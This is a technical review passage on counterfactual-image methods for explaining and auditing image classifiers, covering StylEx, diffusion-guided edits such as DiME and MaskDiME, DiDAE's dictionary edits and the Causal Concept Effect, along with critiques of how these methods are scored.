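*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, which works on larger and more realistic pictures. It builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that converts a latent vector into a long list of *style coordinates*, which control the layers of the generator. Earlier research had shown that a single coordinate often controls a single visible attribute. But a GAN trained without the classifier may not generate the details the classifier uses.

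StylEx therefore brings the classifier into training in two ways. An encoder compresses a real image x into a latent vector, and StylEx attaches the classifier's output C(x) to that vector before passing it to the generator. The generator then produces a reconstruction x′, and training reduces the sum of four penalties:

Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

- L_adv is high if a discriminator can tell generated images from real ones.
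- L_reg is StyleGAN2's standard regularisation.
- L_rec is high if x′ differs from x, whether in its pixels, in a measure of visual similarity or in its encoding.
- L_cls is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between C(x′) and C(x), which is zero if the classifier gives both images the same probabilities.

A search called AttFind then looks for influential coordinates. To explain the answer "dog", for example, it takes a set of images that the classifier doesn't call dogs. It moves each coordinate up and down in each image and records the change in the classifier's score for "dog". It discards coordinates that raise the average score whether moved up or down, then selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect. It removes the images on which that coordinate has a large effect and repeats the search on the rest. Later coordinates therefore tend to explain images that earlier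 ones didn't.

A similar search on a single image changes the most influential coordinate first, then keeps adding the next most influential one, given the changes so far, until the classifier's answer flips. In one example, three changes to a picture of a leaf each had a small effect but together flipped the answer from "sick" to "healthy".

For each classifier, Lang and colleagues used 1,000 random images to measure how often changing up to ten of the top coordinates flipped the classifier's answer. They compared StylEx with two searches on a standard StyleGAN2. One used AttFind, and the other used a correlational criterion, selecting the coordinates whose values differed most between the classes.

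| Classifier | StylEx | Standard GAN, AttFind | Standard GAN, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Sick or healthy leaf | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cat or dog | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

AttFind selects coordinates for their effect on the classifier, so it should do well on this measure. Still, the striking gap on faces shows that a coordinate's correlation with a class can be a poor predictor of its effect on the classifier's answer.

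Including the classifier in training made almost no difference for faces but a large difference for leaves and retinas, where the classes differ in small details. The standard GAN generated only healthy retinas, so no coordinate could add or remove the disease. According to the paper, the rate for cats and dogs was low because the two animals differ in so many ways that ten changes are rarely enough. It took 40 changes to flip the classifier's decision on 94% of the images.

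Even a rate of 100% doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the attribute people see changing. L_cls rewards any pattern that restores the classifier's output, including one too faint for people to notice. A coordinate that visibly adds glasses could also add such a pattern. People in the paper's user study recognised the visible changes, but this doesn't rule out an invisible one. Testing the classifier on photographs of the same people with and without glasses would provide a separate check.

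He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, leave the classifier out of image generation because its shortcuts and calibration errors can affect the images. They separate StyleGAN2's factors into those shared by healthy people and patients and those specific to one group, then swap only the specific ones. This shows how the two groups of images differ but not which of those differences a particular classifier uses, and an auditor needs to know that to find the classifier's shortcuts.

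In *Introducing StylEx*, Lang and Mosseri (2022) stress that the method "explains a classifier, not reality". A classifier may label a face as older when StylEx adds glasses, but the glasses don't make the person older. The effect may come from a bias in the training data.

In *[Re] Explaining in Style*, van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022) rebuilt StylEx in different software. With the original weights for the age classifier, they found the same leading attributes: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. For one face, however, the original paper reported a probability of 17%, while both the new version and the original team's notebook gave 39%. They couldn't check the other classifiers, because the original team had released only one trained model and no training code. The results for leaves and retinas, where training with the classifier mattered most, therefore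 remained unconfirmed.

### Do the altered images stay realistic?

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues argue that an explanation is meaningful only if it describes combinations of feature values that occur in the data. For instance, telling a loan applicant that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan is useless. Keeping to combinations found in the data is an advantage over masking, which can lead a network to classify a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle. But a generative model can also mislead, and its mistakes may be harder to notice because the pictures look normal.

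Reconstruction can introduce error into a latent-factor test, because the classifier runs on images that the model has rebuilt, and rebuilding may remove details the classifier relies on. A VAE with eight latent factors would probably not reproduce the small source tag on the horse photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied. The Fisher-vector classifier might then stop labeling the images "horse" before the tester had changed any factor. Running the classifier on unchanged reconstructions, as in the Fashion-MNIST experiment, would reveal the problem. StylEx trains the generator to preserve the classifier's output, but the classifier could produce the same output for a different reason.

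Developers can avoid this gap by building a classifier that takes the latent factors as its input. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology* describes such a system for embryo images. Changing a factor is then a direct intervention on the classifier's input, but this approach doesn't help explain an existing classifier that takes pixels.

A factor that the generator can't draw is a more serious problem, because its measured effect is zero, the same as for a factor the classifier doesn't use. The standard GAN that drew only healthy retinas is an extreme case. A list of attributes can also leave out factors. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) changes a face's latent code to alter a classifier's answer, then scores the result on a list of labelled attributes. The paper notes that the list is of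 limited use for a gender classifier because it doesn't include hair length.

Learned factors also have no names. People looked at the retinal images from StylEx and decided that one coordinate represented "exudates", a known sign of the disease. *LatentExplainer* uses a language model that accepts images for this task. It gives the model a sequence of pictures in which one factor varies, collects several descriptions and keeps the most consistent one with a certainty score. Consistent descriptions can still be wrong, especially if the factor mixes two properties and only one is easy to see.

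Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, name the factors first. They object that StylEx needs a new GAN for each classifier, requires people to label the coordinates, finds few attributes and handles only single objects such as a face or a leaf. In their method, DiffEx, a vision-language model lists attributes and a text-guided image editor changes them in the image. Every factor therefore has a name, but the test can't find factors missing from the list. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that an edit may change more than the named attribute.

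### Independence that the data don't have

In the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, the VAE's prior makes the factors independent, but the properties people care about are often correlated. Suppose half of a hospital's chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, and chest drains appear in 80% of those and 10% of the others. If one factor controlled only the drain and another only the lung, drains would be equally common in generated images with and without a collapsed lung. A drain without a collapsed lung would appear in 22.5% of generated images, compared with 5% of the real ones.

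A decoder that matched the data exactly would therefore need at least one factor that changes both properties. If a single factor determined whether there was a drain, removing the drain would also have to heal the lung in at least 70% of the images drawn at random for that setting, which show either a collapsed or a healthy lung. If the classifier responded only to the drain, the tester would see the lung heal as the answer changed and might conclude that the classifier had examined the lung. So a decoder that matches the data better can make this test less able to expose a shortcut.

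In StylEx, all style coordinates come from the same latent vector, so they normally vary together. Changing one and freezing the rest can isolate an attribute, but it can also create a combination of coordinates that the generator never produced during training. The procedure does not guarantee that the resulting image is realistic.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest allowing the α factors to depend on one another, but expect such factors to be hard to learn. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) describes the broader task as recovering both the factors and the dependence between them when neither is known. *FlexCausal* (2026) links blocks of latent factors through a causal graph instead of using a prior that treats them as independent. It uses labels as well as images, and assumes that no unobserved variable influences several factors.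 Hospital data may well violate that assumption. For example, the severity of an illness can affect both the treatment and how staff take the X-ray.

Image quality can't tell us which factors are right. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) studied diffusion autoencoders, which use a diffusion model to generate an image from a compact code. Models with the same architecture and training objective produced images of similar quality but had substantially different latent representations.

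### One set of factors for many classifiers

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, reuse one generator for many classifiers. Their system, DiDAE, uses a large pretrained network to turn an image into a list of numbers, and a dictionary of directions in which that list can vary. It shifts the list along one direction, as far as the values in the dataset extend, and a diffusion model generates an image from the result.

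DiDAE finds out which directions matter to a classifier by fitting a linear approximation of it, which predicts the edits that should flip the classifier's answer. It then makes those edits and runs the real classifier on the edited images. A flip counts as verified only if applying the pretrained network to the new image shows that the image moved in the intended direction.

The researchers tested this on a classifier that distinguished fireboats from lifeboats. They had selected its training pictures so that it would use jets of water as a shortcut. For the water-jet direction, the approximation predicted that the classifier's answer would flip in 444 cases. It actually flipped in 109, and 92 of these passed the final check. Another direction, which an automatic tool named "hertfordshire", had 309 predicted flips but only 4 verified ones. Researchers can therefore greatly overstate a factor's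 influence if they rely on calculations in the latent space without generating the images and running the classifier on them.

DiDAE also found a new shortcut in a classifier for freight and passenger cars on railways. A direction automatically named "tracks" produced 40 verified flips. When the researchers retrained the classifier to ignore it, average accuracy across groups of real photographs rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This supports the finding, but the improvement involves very few pictures. The original classifier had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars photographed with tracks.

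The learned factors remain a weak point. On a synthetic dataset of coloured squares, directions learned without labels recovered the colours but mixed the two spatial axes, much as rotation mixed the bar's length and brightness. Bender and colleagues describe DiDAE as "a lens, not a source of semantics", because its verification confirms only that a number changed as intended. The "tracks" direction turned out to represent a view straight down a receding railway line. Moving along it often redrew the whole scene and sometimes removed the car, and the classifier labelled the empty track "freight car".

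## Experiments with diffusion models

DiDAE makes counterfactual images with a diffusion model by moving along a chosen direction. Most other methods of this kind add noise to the picture and then use the classifier to guide the diffusion model as it removes the noise. Their results can look like careful photo editing, but the tester doesn't decide what changes.

### Steering the noise removal

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced the earliest of these methods, DiME. Suppose a classifier labels a face "not smiling" and a tester wants a version of the face that it labels "smiling". DiME proceeds as follows:

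1. It adds noise to the photograph x. After t steps the noisy image is z_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε, where ε is pure noise and a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises. DiME stops at step 60 of 200, which destroys fine detail but keeps the coarse structure.
2. The diffusion model turns z_t into a clean image x_t, without guidance from the classifier.
3. DiME runs the classifier on x_t and computes the gradient of a loss with three parts. One is high while the classifier gives "smiling" a low probability. The other two are high if the image departs from the original photograph, either in its pixel values or in its visual features as another network measures them.
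4. It removes one step of noise from z_t and shifts the result in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left. If the classifier still answers "not smiling", DiME gives the first part of the loss more weight and starts again.

Step 4 draws the next image from a normal distribution with mean μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t)∇L and variance Σ(z_t). The diffusion model supplies μ and Σ, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Computing the exact gradient would mean backpropagating through every denoising step between z_t and x_t, which takes too much memory. DiME instead treats z_t as x_t with noise added, so it can compute the gradient for x_t and divide it by √a_t.

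Step 2 is there because the classifier learned from clean photographs, so its gradients are unreliable on noisy ones. On a sample of celebrity portraits from the CelebA collection, DiME flipped the classifier's answer 97.9% of the time, compared with 19.7% for a version that ran the classifier directly on z_t. Jeanneret and colleagues also added and removed noise without guidance, and 8.6% of the answers flipped, which shows that redrawing alone can change the answer.

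### A faster estimate and two masks

Step 2 also makes DiME slow, at about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model per explanation. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, replaced it with a one-step estimate:

x̂ = (z_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √a_t

Here ε̂ is the noise that the diffusion model predicts in z_t. The estimate x̂ approximates the average of all the clean images that could have produced z_t, so it is blurry when z_t is very noisy. The method, FastDiME, also compares x̂ with the original photograph and, in the second half of the process, restores the pixels that have barely changed. *FiRe* (2026) warns that errors in the one-step estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable, and that FastDiME still doesn't confine its edits well.

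Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, keep the one-step estimate but choose the pixels by the classifier's gradient. At every step MaskDiME computes that gradient on the current clean estimate and builds two masks:

- The larger mask contains the pixels with the largest gradients, 5% of the image for smiles and 10% for age, plus a small margin. Inside it, the guided step updates the noisy image. Outside it, MaskDiME puts back the original photograph with the matching amount of noise.
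- The smaller mask keeps the top half of those pixels, or the top quarter for high-resolution faces. It determines where the new clean estimate replaces the original in the image that goes to the classifier next.

When one mask was used for both purposes, the clean estimate soon looked like the target class. The classifier's gradient then shrank, and the loss terms that favour the original photograph dominated. The smaller mask counteracts this.

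When Guo and colleagues used the one-step estimate with DiME's guidance strength and no masks, the flip rate for smiles fell to 55.2%. Guidance eight times as strong flipped every answer but left visible artefacts, most of which disappeared when they added the masks. On pairs of similar ImageNet classes, such as sorrel horse and zebra, DiME flipped no answers, while MaskDiME flipped at least 99.7%.

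The MaskDiME paper also notes that its edits agree with the classifier's saliency map. This is weak evidence that the edits are in the right place, because the map and the masks both come from the classifier's gradients. A mask this small would also make it hard to discover that a classifier relies on something spread over the whole picture, such as its tint.

### Attacks and invented words

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) starts from an adversarial attack, a search for small pixel changes that flip the classifier's answer. Its method, ACE, adds a little noise to each candidate image and removes it with a diffusion model before the classifier processes the image. This filter destroys the invisible patterns that ordinary attacks exploit, so the search must find changes large enough to survive it. ACE then restores the original picture outside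 the most altered regions and uses the diffusion model to blend the two. Weng and colleagues note that the classifier doesn't guide this last step, so its answer could flip back.

All the methods so far need the classifier's gradients. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) presents TIME, a method that doesn't. TIME uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. It learns one invented word for the whole dataset and another for each class, using the images that the classifier assigns to that class. It then finds the noise from which Stable Diffusion would reproduce the photograph when given the original class's word, and runs the model from that noise with the other class's word.

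TIME flipped the classifier's answer about smiling on 97.1% of high-resolution faces. On street scenes, where the classifier decides whether a car should stop or drive on, it flipped 81.8% of answers but altered most of the picture. Another problem is that a word TIME invents from all the pictures classified as "smiling" describes whatever those pictures have in common, including things the classifier ignores. So although the flip comes from an intervention, TIME chooses what to change based on correlation.

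*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to change an image from one class to another without passing it through noise. The classifier guides the training, and the network then needs no further guidance to generate a counterfactual image.

### What a guided edit can show

Guided edits lie between pixel interventions and factor interventions. A guided edit changes many pixels at once, but unlike masking, it keeps the picture plausible and can change the shape or colour of something without hiding it. However, the experimenter does not set a factor to a chosen value. What changes depends jointly on the classifier, which guides the image towards a different answer, and the diffusion model, which keeps the image looking natural.

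As with learned factors, correlated properties can mislead the tester. When a diffusion model removes a chest drain from an X-ray, it may also re-expand the collapsed lung, so the tester may conclude that the classifier responds to the lung even if it responds only to the drain.

DiME makes this harder to determine because it keeps changing the image after the classifier's answer has flipped. On celebrity portraits, the classifier gave the target class an average probability of 0.92 for DiME's successful images, but only 0.65 when Jeanneret and colleagues stopped the guidance at the first flip. The extra changes make the edit easier to see, but they weren't needed to flip the answer.

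One way to find out which change mattered is to make it in the real world. ACE's edits suggested that an age classifier treats a frown as a sign of age, so researchers photographed one person before and after frowning, and the classifier's answer changed from young to old. The edits also suggested that a smile classifier relies on high cheekbones and red cheeks. That classifier labelled a person with high cheekbones as smiling when they weren't, and red make-up raised its confidence. These are single demonstrations on very few people, but no generative model could have introduced a hidden change.

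Weng and colleagues instead use two classifiers. One detects a suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker, and guides FastDiME to add or remove it. The other is the classifier under test, which is given the edited image but does not guide the edit. They used three sets of X-rays to train classifiers for an enlarged heart. When all the patients with an enlarged heart in the training set had pacemakers, editing the pacemaker changed the classifier's confidence by 0.36 on average. When three-quarters had one, the change was 0.15, and with balanced training data it was 0.12. For collapsed lungs, with chest drains as the shortcut, the changes were 0.13, 0.07 and 0.03.

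A working test should produce this ordering. The 0.12 is harder to explain, since a classifier trained on balanced data has little reason to use pacemakers. Either it uses them anyway or the edit changes something else. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may alter signs of disease along with the shortcut. To limit this, they trained the guiding classifier only on diseased patients and used FastDiME's mask.

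The factors can also be built into the generator. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds a classifier into the diffusion model through named concepts, which a user can switch on and off. This suits a developer designing a new system better than an auditor with an existing classifier.

### Scoring counterfactual images

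Nobody knows the correct counterfactual image for a real photograph, so researchers score edits indirectly. Each of the usual measures can reward a bad explanation:

- *Flip rate* is the share of edits that change the classifier's answer. An invisible adversarial pattern counts as a full success.
- *Realism* usually means the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of the edited pictures with those of real ones. Lower is better. It judges a whole set of pictures, so it can't show that any one edit is believable, and copied pixels improve it. On high-resolution faces, ACE's final step of restoring the original pixels cut its FID from 26.1 to 3.2 and barely changed its flip rate. MaskDiME copies most of each picture too, and Guo and colleagues accept that this may bias the score.
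- *Closeness* measures how much the edited picture resembles the original, for example by whether a face-recognition network takes the two for the same person. DiME scored 98.3% on this test and ACE 99.9%, which leaves little room to compare them. Many faint changes spread over the picture can also score well, although a person would learn nothing from them.
- *Sparsity* is often the number of labelled attributes that change, according to another network. A low number looks good, but if the classifier relies on several attributes, an edit that changes only one conceals the others.
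- *Diversity* measures how much several edits of one picture differ. DiME scored 0.214 and MaskDiME 0.040. Guo and colleagues argue that DiME's score is inflated because it often changes the background.

DiME's inventors noticed the problem with sparsity and proposed a replacement, the Correlation Difference:

CD = Σ_a |c_qa − c′_qa|

Here c_qa is the correlation between the target attribute q (say, smiling) and another attribute a in the dataset's labels, and c′_qa is the correlation between the changes that the edits make to q and a. A low score is supposed to show that a method reveals the classifier's reliance on correlated attributes. DiME scored 2.30, almost the same as an older VAE method (2.36), although DiME had looked clearly better on the number of changed attributes (3.72 against 4.63).

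But this measure compares the edits with the dataset, not with the classifier. Suppose smiling and lipstick are correlated in the photographs and the classifier ignores lipstick. A correct explanation would leave the lipstick unchanged and get a worse score as a result.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that the field has focused too narrowly on image quality and small changes. They also want to judge whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier, easy to understand and complete enough to be useful. They introduced SCE, a gradient-based method that became DiDAE's strongest competitor.

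### Editing one direction at a time

DiDAE stands for Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) was a preliminary workshop version. DiDAE uses an existing encoder, which it leaves unchanged, to turn an image x into a list of numbers z. The encoder is a foundation model, meaning its developers trained it on a broad collection of images. When the encoder is CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, the list has 768 numbers.

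Each image has a coefficient c_k for each direction v_k in the dictionary:

z ≈ z̄ + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …

where z̄ is the average list. Bender and colleagues build dictionaries in three ways:

- With labels, they look for perpendicular directions whose coefficients match the labels as closely as possible. This is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem.
- Without labels, they can use singular value decomposition (SVD). Its first direction is the one along which the images vary most, the second is the one with the most remaining variation, and so on.
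- A sparse autoencoder also works without labels. It learns more directions than the list has numbers, but describes each image with only a few of them. The public dictionary that they use for CLIP has 6,144.

To edit an image, DiDAE replaces one coefficient c_k with c_k′, the highest or lowest value that occurs in a set of validation images:

z′ = z + (c_k′ − c_k)v_k

The list z doesn't contain every detail of the picture, so DiDAE first works out which noise the diffusion model would need at each step to reproduce the original from z. It then generates the new image from z′ with the same noise. If z stays the same, this returns the original picture. Reconstruction alone therefore shouldn't cause flips for faces, where the diffusion model works directly on pixels. For ImageNet photographs, the diffusion model works on a compressed version of the picture, and converting it back to pixels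 may still lose detail.

DiDAE approximates the classifier with a linear function, P(z) = w·z + b, fitted with a penalty so that it uses only a few directions. The approximation predicts that an edit along direction v_k will flip the classifier's decision if the coefficient for v_k can change by −P(z)/(w·v_k) without leaving the range found in the validation images. DiDAE generates images only for those edits and ranks the directions by verified flips. Verification doesn't check whether the other coefficients stayed the same, so a verified flip can still come from an edit that changed several factors.

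### Benchmark results

For the face benchmark, Bender and colleagues trained a classifier for blond hair on pictures in which hair colour and gender matched 98% of the time, and the classifier learned to use both. They then applied six explanation methods. The table shows five of them, including DAE, an older diffusion autoencoder that moves every image straight across the classifier's boundary.

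| Method | Confirmed flips, % of faces | Confirmed flips, % of all flips | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 53.6 | 95.4 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| DiME | 19.5 | 19.9 | 47.4 | 25.0 | 16.0 |
| FastDiME | 8.4 | 28.5 | 35.3 | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| SCE | 96.5 | 96.5 | 29.5 | 22.8 | 23.4 |
| DiDAE | 58.9 | 82.7 | 61.1 | 71.8 | 35.5 |

A flip is confirmed if it also changes the answer of a second classifier, trained separately to imitate the first. Judging by its two figures, DiME flipped nearly every face, but only a fifth of those flips also changed the second classifier's answer. Most of DiME's edits here were faint, low-contrast changes that worked only on the first classifier.

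Sparsity and diversity depend on an evaluation network that measures blondness and maleness. Sparsity is 100 if an edit changes only one of the two and 0 if it changes both equally. Diversity is 0 if two edits of the same face change them in the same proportions, and 100 if the two changes are at right angles.

Gain measures how much the edits help to repair the classifier. A teacher, here an unbiased classifier, picks out edits that flipped the answer without changing the true feature. The researchers add these to the training data with their original labels and retrain. Gain is the percentage of the classifier's error that retraining removes, measured on real photographs with equal weight for each combination of class and shortcut. Bender and colleagues trust this measure most, because an edit that fools every network involved can score well on the other measures. For example, SCE often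 painted masks and textures onto faces, but 96.5% of its flips were still confirmed.

DiDAE's rate of confirmed flips is 58.9%, partly because it changes one thing at a time. If the classifier uses both hair colour and gender, editing the hair colour leaves the gender cue in place, just as whitening one of two black rows still leaves a "bar". So the lack of a flip doesn't show that the classifier ignores hair colour.

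DiDAE had an important advantage over SCE in the comparison on faces, because the researchers fitted its dictionary's two directions to the labels for blond hair and gender. This gave DiDAE information about the shortcut that SCE did not have. The evaluation network learned from the same labels, which Bender and colleagues say also helps DiDAE on sparsity and diversity. On microscope images of tissue, DiDAE used a dictionary learned without labels, and its gain was 35.0 against 22.2 for SCE. This is better evidence for DiDAE, although its result varied by about ten points between runs and SCE had only one run. On synthetic images of coloured squares, SCE did better, with 90.6 against 77.0 for DiDAE. The benchmark did not include MaskDiME.

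### The freight-car case

The classifier for freight and passenger cars was a single linear layer on top of DINOv3, another foundation model. Bender and colleagues had not planted a shortcut. They first explored the dictionary in the usual way, by looking for the directions that respond most strongly to the pictures. The top result was "trains", which doesn't help distinguish the two classes because it applies to both.

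Ranking the directions by verified flips was more informative. Only four of the 6,144 had any. The top one was automatically named "bin", and its edits changed the body of the car, so the researchers accepted it as legitimate evidence. "Tracks" came second and "graffiti" third. Other researchers had already reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars in 2023, which makes it more credible that the ranking finds real shortcuts.

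The paper's first author judged from pairs of pictures that "tracks" was a shortcut. One round of retraining on the edited pictures raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the remaining error. The retraining method assumes that the edits left the car unchanged. Some edits removed it, and unless the automatic filters caught them, the classifier may have learned from pictures of empty track labelled "passenger car".

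Cases with a known answer provide firmer support. In the fireboat test, the water jet that the researchers had planted as a shortcut ranked first, and retraining raised accuracy on photographs without a jet from 93.4% to 98.1%. But they had planted it by selecting training pictures with the dictionary's own water-jet direction, so the dictionary was certain to contain it. When a classifier relied on the background to tell crocodiles from lizards, the researchers had to move two directions at once, and average group accuracy rose from 57% to 64%.

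### Are the directions disentangled?

Bender and colleagues don't prove that the dictionary recovers the true factors, and Locatello and colleagues' result rules out a general proof from images alone. If the directions are perpendicular, moving along one is guaranteed algebraically to leave all the other coefficients in z′ unchanged. But the diffusion model then has to generate a picture from z′, and there is no guarantee that a change in one coefficient will appear as a change in one of the picture's properties. A sparse autoencoder's directions aren't perpendicular, so even the guarantee about the coefficients is weaker.

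The best tests use synthetic images, whose true factors the researchers know. On the coloured squares, DiDAE's edits changed the square or the background but rarely both. In images showing several three-digit numbers, switching off one direction of a sparse autoencoder removed one number and left its neighbours intact. However, the researchers showed only pairs in which exactly one direction had switched off, according to the encoder. In both cases the encoder was trained using the true factors, a large advantage because these aren't known for ordinary photographs.

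For faces, labels determine what each direction means, and the test of whether the directions are separate relies on a network trained with the same labels. For ImageNet, the evidence comes from a person who looks at pairs of pictures and decides what a direction stands for.

Bender and colleagues deleted the gender direction from CLIP's embeddings and retrained a linear hair-colour classifier on what was left. The gain was 22.6, compared with 70.6 when they retrained the same kind of classifier with edited images. They conclude that a foundation model spreads a concept over several redundant directions. If so, an edit along one of them may change only part of the concept, and a classifier that uses the other parts could keep its answer even though it depends on the concept.

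## Experiments that change named concepts

A tester who suspects that a classifier uses hair colour can make versions of each picture with and without blond hair and compare the classifier's outputs. Because the concept is named from the start, the tester doesn't have to search a generative model for a suitable direction and then work out what it means. Making the versions requires either labelled pictures or an image editor that follows instructions. The tester also has to decide what should happen to everything else in the picture.

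### The Causal Concept Effect

Goyal and colleagues define the Causal Concept Effect (CaCE) of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

Here, I is an image, f(I) is the classifier's score for one class, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Each average is over images from a process that can draw a scene with or without the concept, so the effect depends partly on that process.

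Without the two "do"s, the formula would only compare labelled images that have the concept with images that don't. Goyal and colleagues give the example of street photographs where cars and bicycles often appear together. A classifier that recognises bicycles without using cars still gives "bicycle" a higher average score in photographs with cars, because more of them contain bicycles. Editing out the cars would leave its scores almost unchanged.

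This error can be calculated for the paper's images of coloured stripes. Suppose there are equal numbers of horizontal and vertical stripes, 60% of the horizontal ones and 40% of the vertical ones are red, and the rest are green. A perfect classifier, which ignores colour, answers "horizontal" for 60% of the red images and 40% of the green ones, so the simple comparison gives colour an effect of 0.20. In the experiment, the simple comparison gave 0.21, while recolouring the stripes gave 0.00.

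The causal model behind CaCE first draws values for all the concepts together, then replaces the value of C and leaves the others unchanged. Goyal and colleagues point out that this assumes one concept can change without changing the others, which is impossible if two concepts are mutually exclusive.

Because nobody can recolour part of a real scene so exactly, they train a conditional VAE. Its encoder and decoder both receive the class and the concept as labels. They estimate the effect in two ways:

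- Dec-CaCE draws a random code and decodes it twice with the same class label, once with the concept and once without. It averages the difference in the classifier's score over many codes.
- EncDec-CaCE encodes a real image, decodes it with the concept label flipped, and compares the classifier's scores for the real image and the generated one. It works for any chosen set of images, such as the classifier's mistakes.

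### How close the estimates came

Goyal and colleagues tested these estimates on images for which they could measure the true effects. The table includes the stripes and photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with an object pasted in. The second column shows how often the concept (red, or the pasted object) appeared in each of the two classes.

| Images | Share with the concept | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Simple comparison |
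|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Stripes | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Stripes | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

Dec-CaCE was always within about 0.06 of the true effect on these two datasets. EncDec-CaCE often found only half of the effect, and in one case it missed nearly all of it. This may be because EncDec-CaCE compares a real image with a generated one, so any change the VAE makes when rebuilding the image affects the result. Dec-CaCE compares two generated images, so much of that error cancels out.

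Both versions were accurate on coloured handwritten digits, where the effect is measured as the average absolute change over ten class probabilities. The maximum is 0.2, because a complete switch from one digit to another changes only two of the ten. The true effects ranged from 0.058 to 0.094. Both versions' estimates were within 0.005 of them, while the simple comparison was too high by about 0.06.

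The true effect of blond hair on a gender classifier isn't known for real photographs, so Goyal and colleagues estimated it with StarGAN, a GAN that edits facial attributes, and used that estimate as a stand-in. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training set were blond, StarGAN gave an effect of 0.52, Dec-CaCE 0.59, EncDec-CaCE 0.51 and the simple comparison 0.75. The close match between StarGAN and EncDec-CaCE is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures compare real photographs with generated ones.

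They also propose two checks for when the true effect is unknown. If the "concept" is the class itself, the effect should be large, and for the digits it was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. If the concept is a random label unrelated to the image, the effect should be close to zero, and it was 0.003. Failing either check would suggest a serious error, but passing both doesn't prove that the estimate is right.

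In the controlled datasets, the concept was correlated only with the class, by design, and the VAE received the class as a label. In real photographs, a concept may also be correlated with something unlabelled, and a VAE may then generate both. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their VAE could add cars when used to add bicycles.

### Necessity and sufficiency scores

CaCE measures the average change in a score, but a person affected by the classifier may care more about whether its answer would have changed. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, use two probabilities that Judea Pearl defined:

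- *Probability of necessity*: among images that have the attribute and get the positive answer, the probability that removing the attribute would make the answer negative.
- *Probability of sufficiency*: among images that lack the attribute and get the negative answer, the probability that adding it would make the answer positive.

One attribute in the three-by-three example is "complete top row". It is present in 64 of the 512 possible images, all of which get the answer "bar". Breaking the top row changes the answer in 49 of them, while the other 15 still have another complete row. If all images are equally likely, the probability of necessity is therefore 49/64, or about 0.77. Completing the top row of a "no bar" image always changes the answer to "bar", so the probability of sufficiency is 1.

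Alipour and colleagues computed these scores for a classifier that labels faces attractive or unattractive, using 200 random faces from StyleGAN2. They trained a small network to shift a face's latent code until a separate attribute classifier detected the desired attributes, with a penalty for large shifts. Adding heavy make-up or making the face look younger was most likely to change the label from "unattractive" to "attractive".

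To check the scores, the researchers applied the method to a simple formula with known weights that predicted attractiveness from the attributes. The attributes that most often made a face lose its "attractive" label when increased were those with negative weights, such as baldness. But the formula took its inputs from the same attribute classifier that had guided the edits. An edit that fooled the classifier would also have given the formula wrong inputs, so the check couldn't detect such edits.

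The scores assume that the six attributes are independent, but editing one often changed others. Alipour and colleagues first present this as a strength, because it makes the faces more realistic, and later list the failure to separate the attributes as a drawback. The extra changes follow correlations the generator has learned, which may include both real consequences of the intended change and coincidental patterns in the data.

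### Carrying the consequences along

A causal graph can distinguish the effects of changing a factor from coincidental correlations. In 2019, *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* argued that a counterfactual image should include every change that the intervention would cause. Its method uses the graph to work out the new values of all the factors, then gives them to an image generator along with the original photograph. The paper concluded that the generators of the time weren't good enough for this.

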